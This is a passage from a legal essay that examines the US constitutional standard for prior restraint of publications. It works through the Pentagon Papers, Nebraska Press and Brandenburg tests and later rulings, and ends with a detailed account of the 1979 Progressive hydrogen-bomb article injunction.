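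Another item concerned allies. South Korea, Australia and South Vietnam had troops in the war, and Thailand provided the airfields for 65 percent of American sorties. If the documents offended these countries, they might reduce their support, and the United States might have to withdraw its own soldiers more slowly. The lawyers called this "an immediate military impact". That impact depended on a foreign government taking offence and then changing its policy, and on American commanders having no other way to replace the lost support.

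The argument about prisoners of war had a similar structure. American officials were discussing the prisoners in confidence with other governments, not all of them friendly. The lawyers warned that one set of talks would very likely end because of what the newspapers had already printed, and that "the longer prisoners are held, the more will die". No harm in the brief was more serious, and any deaths would have been irreparable. But publication would have led to those deaths only indirectly, through a breakdown in talks and decisions by the captors.

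The sealed brief also cited a 1967 American estimate of how the Soviet Union would react to the war, much of which still applied. Soviet intelligence could have used it to learn how well American agencies understood Moscow and to correct its own weaknesses. This is a real loss to an intelligence service, but it is gradual and hard to trace to any particular event.

The closest match to Hughes's troopship was a set of references to the names and activities of CIA agents still working in Southeast Asia, and to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. A hostile state could act on an agent's name as quickly as a submarine captain could act on a sailing date. The government's lawyers conceded that this might not be "exactly equivalent to the disclosure of troop movements" and claimed only that it came very close. None of the six justices in the majority explained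 why it was not close enough. One possible reason is that nobody in court knew exactly what the newspapers would print, so a judge could hardly find that a particular disclosure would surely cause damage. The *Post* had at first refused to reveal which documents it held, to protect its source, and Gesell complained that he had no indication of what would appear.

Stewart agreed with the executive that some of the documents should not be published, and White was "confident" that publication would substantially damage public interests, but both voted for the newspapers. The decision therefore shows that substantial and even probable damage does not justify a prior restraint when it depends on how foreign governments, negotiators or captors choose to respond.

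The case is much less informative about technical secrets, because the government's main examples concerned diplomacy, alliances and intelligence. The *Times* had told Judge Gurfein that it was printing history, and that the material included no sailing dates, secret plans for future manoeuvres or "data relating to weapons systems or the like".

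## What sure, direct, immediate and irreparable damage means

Stewart did not define the words in his formula, so a judge who applies it to a weapon design or a way of breaking into computers must decide how literally to take each of them. The reading should be loose enough to allow a restraint on reporting a troopship's movements, which Hughes and Brennan both treated as the clear case for one. It should also be strict enough to protect publication of the diplomatic and intelligence secrets in the Pentagon Papers, because the government lost that case.

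### Surely

"Surely" must mean more than "probably", because in the 1971 case the government offered to prove a real likelihood of harm and still lost.

On the strictest reading, the harm must be certain, and the troopship example would not meet that standard because the submarine may be in the wrong place or its torpedo may miss. If one ship in ten sinks after a newspaper prints its sailing date, any given ship will probably arrive, and nobody can honestly swear that publication will sink it.

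The exposure to attack is sure. An enemy who had been searching a whole ocean now knows when and roughly where to wait. Brennan's wording in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision fits this reading, because he demanded proof of an event like "imperiling the safety" of the ship, and the ship is in peril whether or not it sinks. Stewart's word "damage" fits less easily, but soldiers who must cross with a submarine lying in wait are already worse off, and the navy has to use time and escorts to protect them.

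The two readings can lead to different rulings. Suppose a newspaper plans to report that commandos will storm a building in an hour to rescue hostages. The raid may succeed even if the report is published, so a judge who requires certainty that people will die must refuse an injunction. A judge can grant one if the standard requires only certainty that the report will expose the commandos to the risk of a deadly ambush.

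The exposure reading covers the troopship, but almost any leaked secret surely raises some risk, so without a limit "surely" would exclude hardly anything. In 1971 the government could have argued that publication surely exposed American prisoners to a greater risk of long captivity. The troopship differs because the added danger is large and comes from an identifiable enemy with submarines already at sea, and the limit needs to reflect that difference.

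Stewart later accepted a slightly softer version of the standard. In 1976 he joined an opinion by Brennan, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nebraska Press* decision, that described the 1971 standard as requiring "virtually certain, direct, and immediate" harm. "Virtually" allows for a small chance that the harm won't happen, but not for a prediction that rests on a series of guesses. Brennan rejected the claim that news reports would ruin a murder trial. To accept it, a judge would have to guess how prominently the newspapers would run the story, who would see it, and whether there would be a trial at all, since most prosecutions end in a plea bargain.

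### Direct

On the strictest reading, "direct" means that nobody's free choice comes between the publication and the harm. Hardly any publication could meet that requirement. Even when a newspaper prints a ship's sailing date, somebody has to pass it to a submarine captain, who must then decide to fire. The loosest reading covers any harm that a lawyer can trace back to the publication, so the government's 1971 argument about prisoners of war would qualify.

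The captain already wants to sink the ship and lacks only the date, so the newspaper gives him the means. In the 1971 argument, the newspapers would have given foreign governments a motive, because those governments had to read the documents, take offence and change their policy before any harm followed. None of the 1971 opinions distinguishes between means and motive in this way, but the distinction fits both examples and Hughes's treatment of angry readers in *Near*. The U.S. Supreme Court there quoted a New Jersey judge's warning that if violent reactions could justify a ban, "there is no limit to what may be prohibited."

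The names of CIA agents don't fit this distinction well, because they would also have supplied a means of doing harm, yet the government lost on that item too.

A publication that supplies the means to do harm may also leave the user a great deal to do. For example, an article might give the hour at which an embassy's guards change tonight, while an engineering study might explain how truck bombs damage buildings of that type. An attacker could use either, but one relying on the study would still have to find a truck, explosives and a target, and might give up or get caught at each stage. A judge who read "direct" strictly would apply it only to the article, but one who read it more loosely would also apply it to the study if there were good evidence that a particular group had everything it needed except the engineering knowledge.

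In *Nebraska Press*, Justice Lewis Powell also wanted proof that the threat came from "the actual publicity to be restrained", and not from publicity in general. For a technical article, that would mean showing that the danger comes from the article itself and not from textbooks and papers that a capable reader could already consult.

### Immediate

"Immediate" can mean that the harm will come soon, or that it will come before any countermeasure can work. Two hypothetical articles show the difference. One explains how to open a dam's floodgates with a radio signal. Somebody could do it tomorrow, but the operator can disconnect the receiver this afternoon, so the harm is immediate only in the first sense. The other describes a flaw in a pacemaker that a hundred thousand people have. This harm is immediate only in the second sense, because an attacker would need a year to build the equipment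 and surgeons would need five years to replace the devices, too long to protect most of the patients.

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known argument for the second reading in *Whitney v. California* (1927). He thought a danger from speech was imminent only if the harm might occur before there was an opportunity for full discussion. Brandeis was writing about political persuasion, where the remedy is a counterargument. A counterargument can't protect a floodgate, but the same reasoning applies if a repair or an evacuation takes the place of the counterargument.

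Brennan's version of the troopship example also points this way. Hughes had spoken of sailing dates, and a navy that learns they have leaked can keep the ship in port. Brennan's transport is "already at sea", so the navy has lost its easiest countermeasure and the ship has much less chance of avoiding an attack, though Brennan may only have wanted a vivid phrase.

The second reading can stretch "immediate" over decades. Any weakness that nobody knows how to fix would count, however long an attacker needed. Predictions about the distant future are also less reliable, so if a court drops the requirement of "soon", "surely" becomes harder to prove. The safest interpretation for a publisher is that the government must prove immediacy in both senses, which it could still do for a troopship at sea. A government lawyer in the pacemaker case would reply that a year's delay is no comfort to the patients,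 and this seems to me the hardest case for anyone who takes "immediate" to mean "soon".

### Irreparable damage to the nation or its people

Harm is ordinarily called irreparable if money cannot make up for it. On a stricter reading, it is irreparable only if nothing can undo it. Deaths are irreparable on both readings. Almost every disclosure of a secret is irreparable on the ordinary reading, because nobody can make readers forget what they have read. The stricter reading covers less of the harm from a leaked cipher key. Money cannot restore the lost secrecy, but the agency can issue a new key the same day, which limits the lasting harm to whatever an enemy can learn from old messages.

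Irreparable harm is also different from grave harm. A fraud that cost the country's banks $50 billion would be grave, but insurers and the government could replace most of the money. One informant's death is irreparable without being a national catastrophe. Stewart left out the word "grave", so any minimum size has to come from the phrase "our Nation or its people". That phrase could be read narrowly, to mean the country as a whole or a great many of its inhabitants, or broadly, to include one identifiable American. The troopship example involves hundreds or thousands of soldiers, so it does not show where the minimum lies.

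The phrase excludes damage to a business as such. In *Keefe*, the 1971 leaflet case, the Supreme Court found no precedent for an injunction protecting a man from public criticism of "his business practices", according to Justia. A manufacturer may never recover from an article about its unsafe product, but the loss falls on its owners. The position changes when harm to the firm also harms other people. If an article explained how to shut down a utility's generators in January, the relevant damage would be to the households left without heat, not to the utility's share price. The phrase also excludes damage to officials' reputations, which Hughes left to the libel laws.

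Brennan wrote in *Nebraska Press* that judges applying the 1971 exception do not weigh the public's interest in the suppressed information, because the harm is "simply deemed to outweigh" it. That is easy to accept for a sailing date, which few citizens need, but much harder for the pacemaker article, because patients and doctors would want to know about the flaw.

### The test in *Nebraska Press*

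The majority in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) used a different test. The case arose after police arrested Erwin Simants in October 1975 for the murder of six members of one family, and a judge barred the press from reporting his confessions until the court had chosen a jury. Chief Justice Burger borrowed a formula that the appeals judge Learned Hand had written in 1950 in a case against Communist Party leaders. Hand asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

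Burger applied the formula by examining the likely news coverage, whether milder measures would protect the trial, and whether the order would work. He accepted that coverage would be intense and might affect jurors, but the trial judge had not found that milder measures would fail. A court could postpone or move the trial, question jurors closely, isolate them once they were sworn in, or restrict what police and lawyers told reporters. Nebraska law allowed a move only to a neighbouring county, where people had seen the same news, but Burger answered that such a law must sometimes yield to the Constitution.

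The order was also unlikely to work. A Nebraska judge had no authority over publishers in other states. Nebraska's supreme court conceded that even the press groups could have ignored the order if they had not joined the case to fight it. Some of the forbidden evidence had already come out at a public hearing, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that newspapers were free to report it.

Burger's closing sentence makes his test harder to classify because it implies a minimum probability of harm, which Hand's formula does not set. Under that formula, a grave enough harm can justify a restraint even if it is unlikely. Burger wrote that nobody doubted the gravity of an unfair trial, but that its probability "was not demonstrated with the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require." He did not specify that degree. Powell, who joined the majority, would have required a "high likelihood",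 which is less than Stewart's "surely".

The following imaginary publications show where the harm test and the *Nebraska Press* test come apart.

| Publication | Harm test | *Nebraska Press* test |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory method with a small chance of leading to an epidemic | No injunction, because the harm is not sure | Possible injunction, unless the chance falls below Burger's unstated minimum |
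| A flaw that attackers need two years to exploit and nobody can repair | No injunction if "immediate" means soon | Possible injunction, because the formula has no time limit |
| The address of an informant whom police can move tonight | Possible injunction if "immediate" means soon and one death is enough | No injunction, because a milder measure would work |
| A sailing date that a foreign radio station has already broadcast | Probably no injunction, because the newspaper adds little danger | No injunction, because the order would not work |

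The harm test is stricter than the *Nebraska Press* test about probability and timing. The *Nebraska Press* test requires the government to prove that the order is necessary and would be effective. A court may apply both tests, because Stewart's formula states only when a judge must refuse an order. Burger treated the 1971 decision as the background to his own but did not explain how the two fit together. Brennan, Stewart and Marshall would have kept the two separate. They regarded military security as the only exception to the rule against prior restraint the Court had ever recognised, and would have allowed no injunctions against reporting on criminal cases.

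The choice between Hand's formula and Stewart's standard could decide a suit over a dangerous technical article. A government with frightening but uncertain evidence would rely on Hand's formula, while the author would cite Stewart's standard and Burger's sentence about certainty.

### The incitement rule

Speech that urges people to break the law has a separate standard, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The speaker was a Ku Klux Klan leader addressing a local rally, according to the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. The Court held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

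*Brandenburg* requires a lower probability of harm than Stewart did, since "likely" is enough, and it does not mention the harm's gravity. But it adds a requirement about the speaker's purpose, which Stewart's test lacks. An editor who prints a troopship's sailing date to prove that the navy is careless with secrets is not urging anyone to attack the ship, so the incitement rule gives the government no ground for punishing or stopping the article. Stewart's test might still allow an injunction. If a man tells an armed crowd to storm the county jail tonight and the crowd is likely to obey, the state can punish him, even though the damage is neither sure nor national.

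The incitement rule also bears on what "direct" can mean. Each member of the crowd chooses whether to attack the jail, yet the law still holds the speaker responsible, so a third party's choice does not automatically break the link between words and harm. But *Brandenburg* requires the state to prove that the speaker wanted the crowd to attack. Someone who publishes a technical article about a flaw often wants to prevent attacks, and hopes that the people who can repair the flaw will read it first. The government would have to either show that the article encouraged an attack, in order to rely on the incitement exception, or argue that the rule does not cover instructions because they do not advocate anything.

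### The standards later courts chose

Courts do not always use Stewart's formula, even when the government claims a threat to national security. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, applied strict scrutiny instead. Twitter wanted to publish how many secret demands for user data it had received from national security investigators in the second half of 2013. A federal statute lets companies report such numbers only in broad bands. The narrowest bands cover a hundred demands, and the bands start at zero, so a company that has received none cannot say so.

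Twitter argued that the Pentagon Papers case required "extraordinarily exacting" review, a standard higher than strict scrutiny. The court said an earlier Ninth Circuit decision had rejected that argument. It applied strict scrutiny and gave weight to the government's judgment about the facts. The judges read classified declarations that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see, and concluded that publishing the numbers "would risk" showing foreign adversaries which communication channels the government was watching.

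"Would risk" is the kind of language that Brennan called conjecture in 1971. The trial judge, whose decision the Ninth Circuit upheld, required only "grave or imminent harm", so sufficiently serious harm did not have to be immediate. Twitter would very likely have won under Stewart's formula. But the court examined the evidence closely, and so gave the executive less deference than Harlan had wanted in the Pentagon Papers case.

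The decision may not apply to an author who discovers something independently. Twitter knew the numbers only because the government had served it with confidential demands, and the court relied on that fact when it refused Twitter the procedural safeguards that apply to film censorship. A newspaper or a researcher could argue that the lower standard applies only to people who learned the information through a confidential relationship with the government. But the Ninth Circuit chose strict scrutiny because the restriction depended on the content of the speech, which is also true of every order against publishing a hazardous finding.

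In *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused an injunction without using the harm test. Bolton, a former National Security Advisor, had signed secrecy agreements and submitted his memoir for official review. After about four months, the reviewer told him she no longer thought it contained classified material, but he never received written approval and sent the book to his publisher anyway. The government sued days before the release date and asked for an order that would, among other things, tell the publisher to retrieve and destroy copies.

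Judge Royce Lamberth applied the ordinary four-factor test for a preliminary injunction. He found that the government was likely to win because Bolton had probably published classified information in breach of his agreements, and he treated compulsory review of an official's manuscript as constitutional. But the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies in the United States and thousands more abroad, and Lamberth wrote that one person with a copy could spread its contents from a "local coffee shop". He denied the injunction because it could not prevent the harm, and he did not analyze the First Amendment further.

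Lamberth thought Bolton might well have caused the country irreparable harm, but the government lost because it came too late. Burger had raised the same problem when he asked whether an order would work. Lamberth's reasoning suggests that if the books had still been in the warehouse, he would have granted at least part of what the government wanted because of the secrecy agreements. The ruling also gives an author a reason to distribute quickly. A technical paper can reach readers around the world within minutes of going online, and after that a judge who follows *Bolton* would have little left to protect.

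State courts still issue orders against the press over much smaller dangers. The Media Law Resource Center's *Prior Restraint* cites a count of eleven prior restraints against journalists in 2023, the most since the count began in 2017. It also lists a 2025 decision in which New Jersey's supreme court upheld the use of a privacy statute against a local news site that had revealed a police director's street address. That case concerned one official's safety, which is far from the damage to the nation in Stewart's standard.

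The injunctions in the prominent federal press case of 2026 bind the government and protect reporters' access to a building; nobody had asked the court to stop an article. In *N.Y. Times Co. v. Dep't of Def* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described its March order, which barred the Pentagon from enforcing parts of a press-credential policy against *Times* journalists. The court later granted a preliminary injunction on a claim that the department had retaliated against the press, and the government appealed on July 2, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*.

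A New Jersey dispute from the same summer did involve a ban on publishing. *New Brunswick Today*, a community newspaper, had obtained a security video of a school guard confronting a student who was carrying an airsoft gun. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026), Judge Thomas McCloskey first ordered the paper to take the video off YouTube and not to write about it. On July 9 he kept part of that restraint and extended it to all members of the press. A video of one incident at one school, which had already been online, fits poorly with any element of Stewart's formula. Nebraska's supreme court, even while upholding most of the order against reporting on Simants, accepted that courts have no general power to restrain "everybody", and the extension to all members of the press conflicts with that principle too.

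## The hydrogen bomb article: an injunction against technical information

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, holding that the article met Justice Stewart's harm test. The case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, is the main American example of an injunction against publishing technical information. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter disclosing the same secret and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

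### The article and the restraining order

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. Its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, hired the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the production of nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, a handful of undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. He recalled in *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999) that he started by collecting encyclopedia articles on the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the original 1951 design, had written two of them. The text was vague and the captions misleading, but the drawings showed part of the real arrangement, and Morland spent a few months working out the rest.

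Morland wanted to show that the bomb's "secrets" were a hoax and that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. He and the editors knew the article might conflict with the Atomic Energy Act and were willing to provoke a test case.

On February 27, 1979, Day sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Justice White had noted in 1971 that newspapers normally publish before the government knows enough to sue, but Day gave the government a finished manuscript and time to read it.

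This account comes mainly from Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, told them the department objected only to certain passages and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused. On March 7 its lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a temporary restraining order, and the government sued the following day.

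The local judge disqualified himself, so the case went to Warren, who sat in Milwaukee. On March 9 he heard both sides and granted the order. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the manuscript and relied mainly on an affidavit from Sewell. Warren remarked that he would think long and hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", the dictator of Uganda. The example was poor because Uganda had no industry that could have built one.

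### The Atomic Energy Act

In 1979, unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, the government had a statute that allowed it to ask for an injunction. It relied on three provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

The act's definition of Restricted Data, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify or remove it. The definition doesn't require the government to have produced the data, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created Restricted Data even if no official knows about it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike ordinary classified information, it is secret without an official deciding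 that it should be.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* bans disclosure by anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it. A person who does so intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The government accused the magazine under a milder clause, which carries a maximum of ten years and requires only "reason to believe" that somebody will use the data to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". An advantage to any foreign country, even a friendly one, is enough, so the clause is far easier to satisfy than Stewart's formula. Almost any accurate account of a bomb's design would help some country that did not have such a bomb.

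The government's power to sue comes from the U.S. Code's section on injunction proceedings. When the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Department of Energy had inherited, judged that someone was about to violate the Atomic Energy Act, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, which the court "may" grant. The section does not mention the press or set a standard for how likely or serious the harm must be.

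In 1971 Judge Gurfein refused to read "communicates" in the Espionage Act as covering newspapers. Warren held, in one sentence and without giving reasons, that the similar words in the Atomic Energy Act do cover a magazine.

### A contest of affidavits

No witness testified in court. Both sides submitted sworn statements, and Warren kept the most technical ones secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read them. Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have required them to sign secrecy agreements, so their lawyers could not tell them what the secret statements contained.

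Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the government its most persuasive statement. In the excerpts the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), he wrote that the manuscript contained "a number of technical errors" but correctly described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. He did not believe that the public literature revealed those concepts, or that scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them. The secretaries of state, defense and energy predicted damage to national security. In another statement, the government said that the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years after their first fission explosion to develop them, and that the article would shorten the time for others.

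The defence's main technical witnesses also worked at government laboratories. Theodore Postol, of Argonne National Laboratory, argued that a physicist who examined Teller's encyclopedia article carefully would quickly reach Morland's conclusions. Ray Kidder, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had direct experience with thermonuclear devices, having helped to review those that Livermore tested in the Pacific in 1962. Five university physicists gave similar opinions, although they could not legally read Morland's article. The Justice Department had refused security clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two had refused on principle to accept one.

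Three more Argonne physicists predicted in a joint statement that an independent panel might well find the design within reach of many competent scientists using public documents. Warren declined a suggestion that the court appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add opinions to both sides. He then had to choose between conflicting experts whom nobody had cross-examined. He concluded from their statements that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. That describes the evidence fairly, but it is hard to see how such evidence could show that damage would *surely* follow. Given the heavy presumption against prior restraint, he should have resolved the disagreement in the publisher's favour.

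### The last offer

The preliminary injunction hearing was on March 26, which was also the deadline for the magazine's May issue. Warren said he was ready to grant the injunction but first offered the parties an alternative. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, had suggested it and had filed a brief as an outside party.

The federation thought that publication would harm both efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the First Amendment. It expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. It suggested that research in that field might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The federation wanted the parties to settle such conflicts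 outside court.

Warren proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would discuss the disputed passages with both sides and report back in ten days. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. He would issue the injunction if mediation was refused or failed, so the government had little reason to make concessions. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) states that the plea for a settlement failed. The injunction took effect that day.

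The order covered only the Restricted Data in the manuscript, which Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* (1979) put at 3,350 words in all. In practice it restricted more than that. In June remarks preserved by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979), Knoll described a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had written about thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. Knoll's lawyers had told him he could not even say whether the *Sentinel* article was accurate.

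### Was the design secret?

Warren argued that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available, and that countries that learned them could build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Because a nuclear war can start without warning, he compared publishing the concepts to publishing troop movements in wartime. He concluded that the Pentagon Papers decision did not prevent an injunction because the facts and the law were different. He also thought readers could debate nuclear policy without the technical details, and that a court could later correct a wrongful injunction but not a mistake that led to nuclear war.

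The government did not deny that Morland had used public sources, but argued that he had selected and combined the correct ideas, and that the combination was secret even if many of the parts were not. Warren agreed. He pointed out that a team of French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked part of how a chain reaction works, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, although the idea later seemed elementary. He also noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American success.

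The French example supports him. Skilled people can take a long time to find an idea that is obvious once stated, and a correct summary saves them from testing the wrong ones. The count of five countries is weaker evidence, because a country may decide against a hydrogen bomb due to cost, treaty obligations or lack of a military purpose.

Warren also cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, to show that a gifted and persistent person can discover what others would miss. This example fits the defence better, because a foreign government could employ several such people. If a writer with little scientific training could infer the design in months, a country that already had fission bombs could probably do so too.

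The lawsuit also gave foreign readers new information. Before it, they had several incompatible accounts of the bomb and no way to tell which was right. Judge Warren's published opinion described Morland's article as more accurate than any earlier publication. Readers could learn from this that an outsider working from public sources had found the right design, though the opinion did not reveal the design itself.

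### From "could" to "will"

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country would also need a large industry and a group of skilled scientists. He thought it might still help a "medium size nation" avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. The table compares his descriptions of the harm in different parts of the case.

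| Part of the rulings | How Warren described the harm |
|---|---|
| Finding 16, March | The article "could" allow a medium-sized nation to move faster |
| Finding 17, March | Publication "could materially reduce the time" that certain countries need |
| Finding 21, March | Publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up certain countries |
| Fifth legal conclusion, March | There is a "likelihood" of such injury |
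| June ruling | Publication "would likely cause" such injury |

Finding 21 contains most of Stewart's formula, but findings 16 and 17 do not support it, because they establish only that publication could speed up a weapons program. Restating that possibility does not make it a certainty, and no finding between 17 and 21 adds evidence that a country would actually use the article. Elsewhere in the opinion, Warren summarised the harm test as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", which adds "grave" to Stewart's wording and omits "surely".

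A defender of Warren's ruling could reply that he was uncertain only about which country would benefit. Dozens of governments could read the article, so at least one would probably gain from it even if any particular government did not. This is a reasonable argument for "likely". To reach "surely", the government would have needed evidence of a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb, already had fission weapons and lacked the article's ideas. Warren named no such country in his opinion.

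The word "immediate" is just as difficult to apply. At the historical pace of two to nine years, a country that read the article in May 1979 might have tested a bomb in the 1980s. Other governments would have had time to respond by controlling exports of nuclear material or pressuring that country. Morland and his editors believed that controlling material, not information, would prevent proliferation.

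Warren replied that time can matter. He cited Hitler's V-1 and V-2 missiles, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. That is a good reason to want a delay, but it does not make harm that is years away immediate, unless "immediate" covers any harm worth postponing.

### Troop movements

To fit the article within *Near*'s exception for troop movements, Warren argued that war had changed since 1931. Machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers, and a nuclear war could begin with no warning or time to prepare.

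This confuses a missile's flight time with the time between publication and an attack. A missile carrying a hydrogen bomb might arrive within half an hour of launch, but before an article about the bomb could lead to an attack, a government would have to decide to build the weapon, build it, and choose to use it. In the troopship example, by contrast, the enemy is already able to attack and lacks only the sailing date.

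The comparison works better for the kind of information. A bomb design and a sailing date both give a reader the means to do harm, not a motive. A design stays useful for decades, while a sailing date is worthless once the ship has arrived. Brennan's 1971 remark about a "nuclear holocaust" also supports Warren's ruling, though Brennan still required certainty of harm.

### The differences from the Pentagon Papers

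Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not protect the magazine. The first was that the Papers were historical, describing events from three to twenty years earlier. The bomb's design, which dated from 1951, was even older, but it still worked. Warren's distinction makes sense if it concerns whether an enemy can still use the information rather than how old it is.

Warren's second reason was that the government in 1971 had offered no cogent reason for secrecy beyond possible embarrassment. This was Judge Gurfein's view, but Warren also attributed it to the Supreme Court, which had agreed only that the government had not met its burden. Justices Stewart and White, whose test Warren was applying, expected real damage from publication and still refused an injunction. Warren therefore understated the 1971 evidence, which made the evidence in his own case seem to exceed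 the standard for an injunction by a wider margin.

Warren considered the statute the most important difference from the 1971 case. The difference did matter, since three justices in that case had counted the lack of a statute against the government. But the Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask for an injunction, and is not itself evidence that an article will do immediate harm. Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the act, a claim that depends entirely on his findings about harm.

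### What readers needed to know

Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details about the bomb to debate nuclear policy. He noted that the government wanted only to delete certain passages and that the magazine could still criticise secrecy and nuclear weapons as harshly as it liked.

Most articles on nuclear policy don't need technical details about weapons. A voter can have a sound opinion on a test-ban treaty without knowing how one part of a warhead heats another. But Morland's article was about secrecy, and the technical passages were his evidence. He claimed that an ordinary person could discover the government's most important secret from public sources. Without those passages, readers would have had to trust him, and the government could have replied that he had found nothing important. Morland also argued that officials used the secret to exclude critics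 from debate: "If you didn't know it, your opinion didn't count."

Warren would presumably answer that the government's lawsuit had proved Morland's point for him. That is partly true, although Knoll could not say publicly which parts of the article were correct. The answer also would not help an author whom the government silenced before anyone heard of the dispute.

Warren is also inconsistent about how much an injunction would harm the magazine. He wrote that it would curtail the magazine's First Amendment rights "in a drastic and substantial fashion", but concluded in Finding 20 that, on balance, it would not substantially harm the defendants. That finding helped satisfy the ordinary four-factor test for an injunction.

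### The disparity of risk

Warren gave the most weight to a comparison between two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge's error, he wrote, but they cannot restore lost lives. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also ranked the right to life above freedom of the press, reasoning that nobody can enjoy a free press without being alive.

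The case offers some support for the claim that a mistaken injunction is easier to correct than a mistaken publication. The magazine eventually printed the article, by Morland's account unaltered and six months late. News often loses its interest when it is delayed, but the design did not. A preliminary injunction also leaves the court able to decide either way after trial, and publication would have removed that choice.

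Warren's conclusion goes far beyond his findings. He found that a weapons program might finish sooner, but he weighed press freedom against the death of everyone without saying how likely the one was to lead to the other. He asked whether the choice between life and press freedom was so stark, and answered, "Only time can give us a definitive answer." Because his comparison leaves out probability, a government could make it about almost any weapons technology.

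It also leaves out what the injunction could achieve. The disparity favours an injunction only if stopping this magazine from publishing would keep the information from the countries that wanted it. In *Nebraska Press*, three years earlier, Chief Justice Burger had treated the effectiveness of an order as a separate question. Warren did not examine that question properly until June, when the defendants asked him to lift the injunction.

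### The secret comes out

By then the defendants had found two old weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake. The reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The defendants also cited the *Sentinel*'s articles and others in *Fusion* magazine.

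Warren's second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated June 15, kept the injunction in place. He explained that the public might already have had access to two of the concepts in March, and that the injunction had rested on the third, radiation coupling. He dismissed the recent magazine and newspaper articles as speculation that touched on radiation coupling only vaguely. He held that declassifying the reports by mistake had not legally put them in the public domain, and noted that the library had removed them once officials discovered the error.

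Warren relied on Colby, one of the secrecy-contract cases, for the distinction between official disclosure and rumour, but Morland had signed no such contract. The distinction has some factual basis, because a foreign scientist would trust a weapons laboratory's report more than a newspaper's guess. But the library documents were the laboratory's own reports, so they were reliable as well as available.

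Warren could not determine whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He called it a matter of "conjecture" and left the injunction standing. This seems the weakest part of either ruling, because the government had to justify the restraint, and nobody could be sure Morland's article would give other countries the secret without knowing whether they already had it.

The magazine's lawyers also made the tactical mistake of delaying the appeal. They waited two weeks to file a notice of appeal, proposed a slow schedule, and took 81 days to file their opening brief. When they asked for a faster hearing, the appeals court largely refused. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morland v. Sprecher*, decided on July 2, 1979, held that they had given up any right to a faster hearing. The hearing remained scheduled for September 10.

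Meanwhile, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the design in a letter to another senator. The *Madison Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter on September 16, and several other papers threatened to do the same.

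The government then abandoned the case. According to *The H Bomb Case*, the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

### After publication

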